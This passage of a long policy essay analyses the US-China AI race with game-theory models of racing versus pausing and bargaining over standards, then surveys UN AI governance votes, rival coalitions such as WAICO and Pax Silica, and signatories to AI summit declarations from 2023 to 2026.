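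One of their own examples requires much more trust. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and gives itself a 90% chance of controlling it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for waiting, so a government that puts survival first will build. It would wait only if it were more than 90% sure of China's restraint. If the risks of war and a coup raised the danger of building to 40%, it would need to be only 60% sure.

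*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple rule for telling a prisoner's dilemma from a trust game. Suppose nothing changes if neither state builds superintelligence, and a disaster would be *k* times as bad as victory would be good. A state whose rival holds back does better by building only if the risk of disaster is below 1/(1 + *k*). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk of more than 10% makes this a trust game. If the two are equally large, the risk has to exceed 50%.

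This rule does not include the cost of defeat because a rival that holds back cannot win. But people in power may not weigh victory and disaster as an impartial observer would. One commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence could spare a decision-maker from ageing and death, which might make victory look very attractive.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out how bad a catastrophe would have to be before pausing served a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause, meaning to halt temporarily to make development as safe as possible, and one of them eventually wins. The winner's AI is completely safe if that state paused, but if it raced, the safety level *s* is 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance that the AI escapes control.

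A state gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 0 it does not matter who wins, and at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner's AI escapes control, both states get −*C*, whichever of them built it. *C* can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can do a state more harm than victory does it good. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy.

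The capability gap, Δ, measures how far one state is ahead. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)),

where *σ* stands for uncertainty. This is the curve that Emery-Xu and colleagues used, with *σ* equal to one divided by their decisiveness, *m*. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formula, however, one of the two states always wins, so *σ* works more like luck.

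Racing beside a rival that pauses helps a state as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. How much this changes the odds depends on *σ*, so the model uses the ratio *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Beside a rival that pauses, the state does at least as well by pausing if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Beside a rival that races, it does at least as well by pausing if

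*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Suppose two states are equally capable, so that *P* is 0.5, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. For that state, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6.

The second threshold is much higher, at about 8.9. If a state pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win with an unsafe system. The table gives a state's expected payoff at three values of *C*.

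| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races alone** | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| **It pauses alone** | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When *C* is below 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by copying the other, as in a trust game. Above 8.9, each does better by pausing even if the other races.

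Within the middle range, the required trust falls quickly as *C* rises. A state that considers a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good (*C* = 2) has to be about 79% sure that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. A state that considers it five times as bad (*C* = 5) has to be only about 20% sure. A modest inspection scheme might therefore be enough for the second state but not for the first.

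Restraint is easier when luck matters more. With *σ* at 0.2, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning to only 68%, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage has a similar effect. With *W* at 0.7 and *σ* back at 0.1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

These thresholds are lower than one might expect, partly because in the model a pause removes all the risk and one of the states still wins the full prize afterwards. If a pause left a 5% risk, and safety reduced speed at the same rate as before, the first threshold would rise from about 1.6 to 2.0. A permanent ban would be harder to justify than either kind of pause, because no state would ever win the prize.

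### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion can arise only when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, again with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader has little to gain from racing and will pause, even if its rival races, once *C* exceeds about 1.35. The laggard will pause only if *C* is at least 3.56. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

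At *C* = 2, for example, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which it considers worth the danger. The leader could restore its 88% chance by racing too, but this would raise the risk of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%, so it accepts the lower chance. Verifying that the leader has paused would not persuade the laggard to pause, because the laggard benefits from racing while the leader pauses. The laggard would need a better offer, such as a guaranteed share in the benefits of the leader's AI. If that lowered *W* to 0.7, the laggard would pause once *C* reached about 2.2.

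The Trust world disappears once the leader's chance of winning an even contest exceeds about 79%. This complicates the claim that the United States and China merely lack trust. If the United States has a commanding lead, as its share of computing power suggests, then in the model the obstacle is China's wish to catch up. If the two are close, as counts of notable models suggest, a lack of trust may well be the obstacle. The model also gives little support to the view that the leader should race, since the leader has the least to gain from racing.

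### Choosing a speed

The contest lasts for years, so treating it as a single choice between racing and pausing is crude. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, works through a series of games and finds that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies developers that can change speed at any moment.

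In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, full racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once that firm goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive, either stays constant or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety research.

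Until then, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep to the pace of safety research, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*). Keeping to that pace lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is worth it only if the hazard from racing is at least that large.

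The calculation changes for a firm whose rival will race regardless. If it slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of its own growth and gets no slowdown from its rival in return. Racing remains stable until the hazard exceeds this larger amount. The two amounts divide the possibilities into three:

| Hazard from racing | What is stable |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)** | Only racing |
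| **Between the two amounts** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above (1 − *g*)*α*** | Only pacing |

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

Suppose *α* is 0.4 a year, *β* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5. The two cutoffs are then 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year, both firms race. At 0.15, they may either race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other. At 0.25, only pacing is stable. If faster safety research raised *g* to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and a hazard of 0.15 would rule out racing. Faster safety research favors restraint because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

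Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model about firms that maximise profits. They suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but do not argue the point. Like rival firms, the two states can watch and respond to each other, and a disaster would hurt both. A government should also have more reason than a firm to fear a disaster, since it has citizens to protect as well as income. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted wider losses to society.

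States may also care more than firms about relative position. In the model this would mean a *β* almost as large as *α*, so each state's progress would nearly cancel out the other's. The lower cutoff would then be close to zero, because racing together would gain the two states almost nothing, while the upper cutoff would not move. Pacing would be possible at almost any level of risk, but racing would also be possible over a wide range of risk levels, and two bitter rivals could easily be stuck in a race that benefits neither.

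Applying the model to states raises two larger difficulties. First, the race in the model has no end, whereas advocates of racing expect superintelligence to end the contest before anyone could punish the winner. Second, pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up, perhaps after racing a little further. An American government that accepted the whole argument would still have to defend giving up its lead over China. If AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the leader will not wait at all, because safety research would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime. This worry is more than theoretical, because the United Nations panel found that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

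### What leaders believe

All these models calculate what a state should do given certain risks, but governments act on what they believe the risks are. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on whether the United States and China both believe that the dangers of racing outweigh the benefits of coming first. Roussel and colleagues treat the damage from a catastrophe as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs to future work.

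Their 15% risk is an assumption. They point to median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, and to a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They also cite an older survey's estimate of a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The surveys covered the effects of advanced AI in general, and none measured how much danger a state adds by racing when it could have paused.

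The results depend heavily on how likely a leader thinks racing is to cause a catastrophe. If a leader thinks that racing brings the same gain in speed but only a 5% risk of catastrophe, the thresholds for equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6.8 and 32. At a believed risk of 1%, they are about 38 and 171. A leader who thinks the risk is zero will never pause, however bad a catastrophe would be.

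Even officials who believe in the danger may not choose restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, an official who considers defeat as bad as extinction sets *W* at 1 and *C* at 0, and will race against an equal rival despite the 15% risk.

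Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously, but most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll that year in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month, and a May 2024 agreement in Seoul to form a network of AI safety institutes. All of this came before the February 2025 Paris summit, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration. Their main later evidence is an October 2025 poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. That poll is evidence of voters' views, which governments have not followed.

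The more recent evidence on leaders is mixed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that President Trump responded the next day by accepting a need for some regulation but blaming the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He added that "whoever wins AI wins". Taken at face value, these remarks suggest that he thinks the risk is very low and the winner's advantage very high, the combination that most favours racing in all of these models.

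China's president, Xi Jinping, has sounded more worried. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked the delegates, "How to get along with thinking machines?" But the speech did not commit China to any limit on its own development, and a leader who wanted other countries to slow down could have given the same speech. Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, which reads as a complaint about American controls on chips.

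Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that this story was almost entirely the creation of people associated with the United States. If they are right, the two countries could still agree on restraint before a full race begins.

One unconvinced government could be enough to cause a race. Suppose one of two equal states rates the harm from a catastrophe at 5 and the other rates it at 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would prefer that both pause, but knowing the second will race, it does better to race too. A Chinese leadership that feared losing control and took Trump at his word would be in the first state's position. It would pause alone only if it rated the harm above 8.9, or above about 16 if it believed it was 0.2 behind.

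## The view that states are fighting over whose rules prevail

In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the United Nations scientific panel on AI. The panel reviews existing research, and Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs deliberately declined to recommend policies. Because the panel cannot slow down anyone's AI programme and requires no promises from states, neither fear of falling behind nor doubt that a rival would keep its promises explains the vote very well. Perhaps many governments want common rules but disagree about whose rules they should be and who should gain from them.

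### Choosing between agreements

The political scientist Stephen Krasner made the general argument in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), a study of how states dealt with broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and the observation of other countries from space. Much research on international cooperation at the time started from the prisoner's dilemma and looked for institutions that could supply missing information and monitoring, so that states could escape an outcome that was bad for all of them. Krasner thought that in communications, states instead had several possible agreements that would each leave everyone better off than having none, and that they fought over which one to adopt.

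An agreement lies on the Pareto frontier if no change to it would help one party without hurting another. When states are choosing between such agreements, even a well-designed institution cannot please them all. Krasner argued that relative power then decides the outcome.

Suppose states A and B have different standards for testing AI systems. Both would gain from a common standard, because their companies could sell in both markets after passing a single test. But each state's companies already meet its own standard, so each state would prefer the other to switch.

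| Choice of standard | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. It has two stable outcomes, one for each common standard. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither state gains by cheating once they have agreed. If both use A's standard, B gets 2, and it would get only 1 by going back to its own. Inspections would therefore not help. More trust would not settle the dispute either, because A and B can each be sure that the other will keep an agreement and still disagree about which one to make.

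Let *q* be the probability that B insists on its own standard. If A also insists on its own, its average payoff is 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. If A gives way, its average payoff is (1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 1 + *q*. Insisting is therefore better for A as long as *q* is below three quarters. If each government thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other will give way, both will insist, and each will get 1 instead of the 2 it would have got by giving way.

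Power matters because it affects what a state gets if there is no agreement. Suppose so many countries already use A's technology that A gets 3 without any common standard. A will then refuse B's standard, which is worth only 2 to A. B still gets 1 without an agreement, so it does best to adopt A's standard. But if B objects to A's standard on principle and would rather have no common standard, the two states will not agree on rules.

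Krasner found no international rules for broadcasting and remote sensing, where states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. Stronger states did as they pleased. States created rules for telecommunications and the radio spectrum, where they needed to coordinate and power was more evenly spread. They later changed those rules when new technologies shifted the balance of power.

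The United States has far more computing power than China, so if computing power is a good measure of bargaining strength, AI looks more like broadcasting. Krasner's argument suggests that an American government would then stay out of common institutions and wait for others to adopt its technology. That is close to what American officials have said they are doing since 2025.

The payoff table fits some AI rules better than others. Two states could easily want the same definition of an AI incident and have no reason to cheat on it. But a state might agree to a ban on superintelligence and still be tempted to break it.

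### Holding out for better terms

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that scholars need not choose between a bargaining problem and a prisoner's dilemma, because states usually face both, one after the other. There are almost always many ways to write a treaty, so states first have to bargain over the terms and then enforce what they agreed.

For example, a freeze on computing power at today's levels would preserve the American lead, while an equal cap for the United States and China would erase it. The same inspectors could check either limit. A breakthrough in verification would therefore make both treaties more feasible, but it wouldn't help the two governments agree on which to sign.

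Fearon also found that the patience that helps states keep an agreement gives them more reason to hold out for better terms. The more they care about the future, the more the terms matter to them.

The numbers in the table can illustrate this. Suppose A can accept B's standard now and get 2 in every round, or hold out for one round and get 1. After that, B gives way with probability *h*, which earns A 4 in every later round. Otherwise A accepts B's standard and gets 2. As before, *d* is the weight that A gives to the next round. Holding out is better if

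1 + *d*(2 + 2*h*)/(1 − *d*) > 2/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d*(1 + 2*h*) > 1. If *d* is 0.5, A needs a better than even chance that B will give way. If *d* is 0.8, anything above one in eight is enough. The patience that makes a deal easier to enforce can therefore delay it.

Fearon thought this might explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation did. If the same logic applies to AI, governments should fight hardest over rules they expect to last and agree easily on declarations they expect to have little lasting effect. The New Delhi declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, fits that prediction. The refusals at A Coruña fit only if the two governments expected that text to shape later, firmer rules.

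### What each side asks for

The American case against global AI rules starts from the belief that they would slow innovation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects this position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan, the administration complains that international bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. Kratsios also dismissed concern about existential risk, one of the main reasons for having global rules, as an "ideological fixation".

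But Washington does want global AI standards, and it wants them to be American. CSIS notes that an executive order of July 2025 seeks the worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. Kratsios offered to help partner countries build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was blunter. In a post quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

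China argues that a few should not control a technology that affects every country. At the same Security Council debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", evidently meaning American export controls, and said he wanted states to develop norms and standards by consensus. China's own action plan, released three days after the American one, makes the United Nations the main forum for AI governance and emphasises closing the digital divide. CSIS sees self-interest behind this principle, because rules made by consensus would dilute American influence and supporting them would earn China goodwill. Rules about access would also require little of Chinese developers.

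Developing countries mostly want the means to build and govern AI themselves. When the General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that often takes joint positions with Beijing. The delegate said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its core priorities, notably "robust capacity-building" (help with computing power, data, skills and institutions) and meaningful participation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

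Governments' priorities differ from those of many people outside government. Before the first UN dialogue on AI, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency. A government whose country has hardly any AI industry may reasonably care more about being left out than about losing control of systems it does not have. It also has a vote in the General Assembly, which gives the leading powers a reason to seek its support.

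The European Union wants governments to begin with an agreed account of the facts. Its statement in Geneva called for a "credible, independent scientific baseline" to help avoid a race to the bottom, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an article by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). This proposal affects who has influence, even though it sounds neutral. The EU already has a law that regulates AI according to risk, and authoritative evidence about risk would make that approach easier to defend abroad. Many developing countries have instead stressed the right of states to shape the panel. CSIS describes a tension between that demand and the Western preference for independent experts chosen on merit.

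These positions leave room for a trade in which the United States could offer access to its technology and developing countries could support the safety rules that Europeans want. However, the current American government does not want those rules, so it has little reason to make this trade.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

American officials often defend American standards by saying that the country is in a race with China. Describing AI development as a race may itself do harm. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

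The trust game shows how such talk could come true. With the payoffs used earlier, A cooperates only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will. If speeches about a race lower A's estimate from 70% to 60%, A stops cooperating. B then has good reason to stop too, even if it had no plans to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because both states would have pressed ahead anyway. Anyone who calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore assuming that restraint was possible.

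Talk of a race could also make bargaining harder. If voters and officials see any Chinese proposal as a bid for dominance, an American government that accepts one will look as though it has lost. That would lower A's payoff from using B's standard, which is 2 in the table above, perhaps so far that A would prefer no agreement.

An early response to the argument, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), held that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Ó hÉigeartaigh himself later went further, writing in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the story of a race between the two countries for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and in his view the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

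In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the leadership had not made it a national priority. Its AI+ Initiative aimed to spread existing AI through the economy. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring paths to general AI, but only cautiously.

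Some evidence also suggests that the narrative has affected relations between the two countries. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out in 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there complained about the plan's first line, which says the United States is racing for global dominance. The line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions.

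One anecdote cannot show that China has sped up because of American rhetoric, and much of this research comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors. The American fears also had a real trigger in the State Council's 2017 announcement that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The Biden administration took the contest seriously enough to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which gave Chinese planners a concrete reason to see the rivalry as real.

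China may be changing as well. In July 2026, experts at a forum organised by Tanner and colleagues observed that Chinese companies now talk about AGI and superintelligence much as American ones do. They disagreed about whether recent American models and policies had begun to change how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that the race narrative could push China into racing even if it is not racing now.

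Some people who repeat the story benefit from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and companies use national security language to avoid regulation at home. This is a reason to be suspicious of the story, but it doesn't make it false. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, raises an objection closer to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, that neither country can achieve true dominance in AI.

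### From consensus to a recorded vote

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without a vote. The United States could have asked for one but didn't, although it was clearly willing to stand alone. At the same meeting, it requested a vote on a routine text on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. That text passed by 114 to 1.

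Six months later, when the Assembly was due to appoint the panel's members, the United States did ask for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

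Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained because of a Russian nominee with links to Russian state institutions, not out of agreement with Washington. Several of America's closest partners, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

The American delegate also said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. This is the language of a race, but the panel has no power to regulate. It can produce an account of AI's risks that other governments will cite when they write rules, and the American objection makes most sense as an objection to giving the UN that kind of authority. Other governments evidently saw that the panel's agenda mattered. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while Britain wanted it to publish its procedures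 for using evidence and handling disagreements.

The choice of forum matters because a country's influence varies so much from one to another. The United States has far more AI computing power than any other country, but in the UN General Assembly it has one vote out of 193. China also has one vote, but its position on development is much closer to the majority's. Each country therefore prefers to settle the rules in forums where it has more influence.

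Still, the vote does not prove that states are fighting over AI rules. The American delegation had made a similar argument against the text on former Soviet republics, saying that it duplicated other work and distracted the UN from peace and security. A government that dislikes the UN in general would probably have opposed the panel even if AI gave nobody an advantage.

American policy has also changed faster than American interests. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration backed the Bletchley declaration and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The second Trump administration refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 and by September was rejecting global governance outright. The United States was a leading AI power throughout. Krasner's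 argument about power helps explain why it is able to refuse, but the reversal seems to have resulted more from what the new government believed about innovation, risk and the UN.

### Geneva

The United States skipped the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025 but attended its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

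This was an easy way to keep a voice in the process without giving the process much authority. It also means that American opposition to the dialogue had softened a little since the year before, or at least Washington saw some risk in leaving the dialogue to China.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas where the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found emerging agreement. First, AI offers great benefits but has wide-ranging effects, and countries need capacity as well as access. Second, gaps in computing power, skills and institutions determine who can develop and govern AI. Third, governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

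Nobody would have to give anything up to accept these points. They offer something to most of the groups present, including the emphasis on capacity that developing countries wanted. They describe the UN as "a distinctive convening platform", a much smaller role than the central one China has proposed for it. Some experts at the forum of Tanner and colleagues saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

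### Rival coalitions

China and the United States have both been recruiting partners outside the UN. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. At a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement called the AI Opportunity Partnership. Tanner and colleagues describe all three.

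| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Led by** | China | United States | United States |
| **Signatories, July 2026** | 29 | 24 | 35 |
| **What they signed** | An agreement to establish an organisation | A non-binding declaration | A joint statement |
| **Main purpose** | Cooperation and development | Secure supply chains | Growth through AI |

WAICO has the most formal founding text of the three, but experts at the forum thought it was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They suggested that China had done more to strengthen other countries' capabilities by releasing open models, which anyone can download, than through diplomacy.

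Pax Silica has a little more money and at least one practical project. The State Department plans three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. They are meant to create a system that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speeds up their shipment, starting with a trial at Panama's ports. The experts thought this funding was small for such an ambitious initiative, and several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

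Many of its signatories had a more immediate wish for reassurance that they would keep their access to the most advanced American systems, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Joining an American coalition evidently does not guarantee access to American AI. Some companies are already turning to Chinese models because they are cheaper or easier to get, or using both Chinese and American models.

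None of the three texts is known to limit its members' AI development. The coalitions therefore compete over whose chips, models and institutions other countries will depend on, rather than over how strict safety rules should be. This competition could still affect the rules later, because technical standards tend to spread with the products that use them. The experts thought that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

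WAICO had no Western signatories and few African ones, so the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, which all joined Pax Silica in June 2026, belong to the American coalition but not to WAICO. Pax Silica's overlap with the UN process is more revealing. Costa Rica and El Salvador also joined Pax Silica that June, after Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the UN scientific panel with Spain and El Salvador had co-chaired the dialogue in Geneva. Like the EU, both support a UN panel that the United States voted against, and they do not seem to think that they have to choose between it and an American plan for supply chains.

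### Steps towards common rules, or substitutes for them

Coalitions could make a wider agreement easier. A small group of like-minded countries can agree on definitions and procedures faster than 193 governments can, and two groups that have done this then have specific differences to work out. One expert at the forum compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

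They could also make it easier to do without one. In the earlier table, A and B each got 1 if they failed to agree on a standard. Suppose each now has a coalition of partners that use its standard, which raises that figure to 2.5. Accepting the other's standard is worth only 2, so each now keeps its own whatever the other does, and the world ends up with two standards.

But even then, both sides would gain from a compromise worth 3 to each. Strong coalitions would keep either side from simply accepting the other's standard, so a common standard would have to give each side more than the other's standard does now. It could do this by mixing the two standards or by offering something else in return, such as easier access to chips.

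So far the coalitions have probably done more to replace common rules than to prepare for them, since neither has produced a testing standard or a reporting system that the other could adopt. Several experts at the forum feared that the two coalitions together would reinforce the tendency to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. They were also sceptical that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open models and reporting AI risks that could spread through the financial system. The two countries could share warnings about such problems without either adopting the other's technology or joining its coalition.

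## Who signed the AI summit declarations from 2023 to 2026, and why

Since November 2023, governments have held four general summits on AI, each producing at least one declaration. The summits are a useful test of the three explanations because many of the same governments had to decide on a new text every six to twelve months. The United States endorsed the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul, refused the one from Paris in February 2025, and endorsed the one from New Delhi a year later. Its rivalry with China lasted throughout, and President Trump was in office for the last two decisions.

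| Text | Signatories | US | UK | China | What the signatories undertake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | To identify the risks of the most advanced AI together and build their own policies to address them |
| **Seoul Declaration** (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | To support AI safety institutes and cooperation between them |
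| **Seoul Ministerial Statement**, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | To work on thresholds for severe risk, ideally with proposals before the Paris summit |
| **Paris statement**, February 2025 | 58 countries and 2 organisations | No | No | Yes | To start a UN dialogue and scientific panel, and to continue work on transparency |
| **New Delhi Declaration**, February 2026 | 90 countries and 2 organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing specific; they take note of voluntary initiatives |

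News reports give different totals for the same declaration, mainly because some count organisations as countries and because governments kept joining after the summits ended. For the Paris summit, the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The technology site eWeek reported 60 countries, which matches that list if the two organisations are counted. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported 61.

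India delayed the New Delhi Declaration by a day to collect more signatures. On 20 February its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed and he hoped to pass 80, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The first published total was 86 countries and two organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A host that wants this many signatures has good reason to remove anything that might deter a government from signing.

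### Bletchley and Seoul

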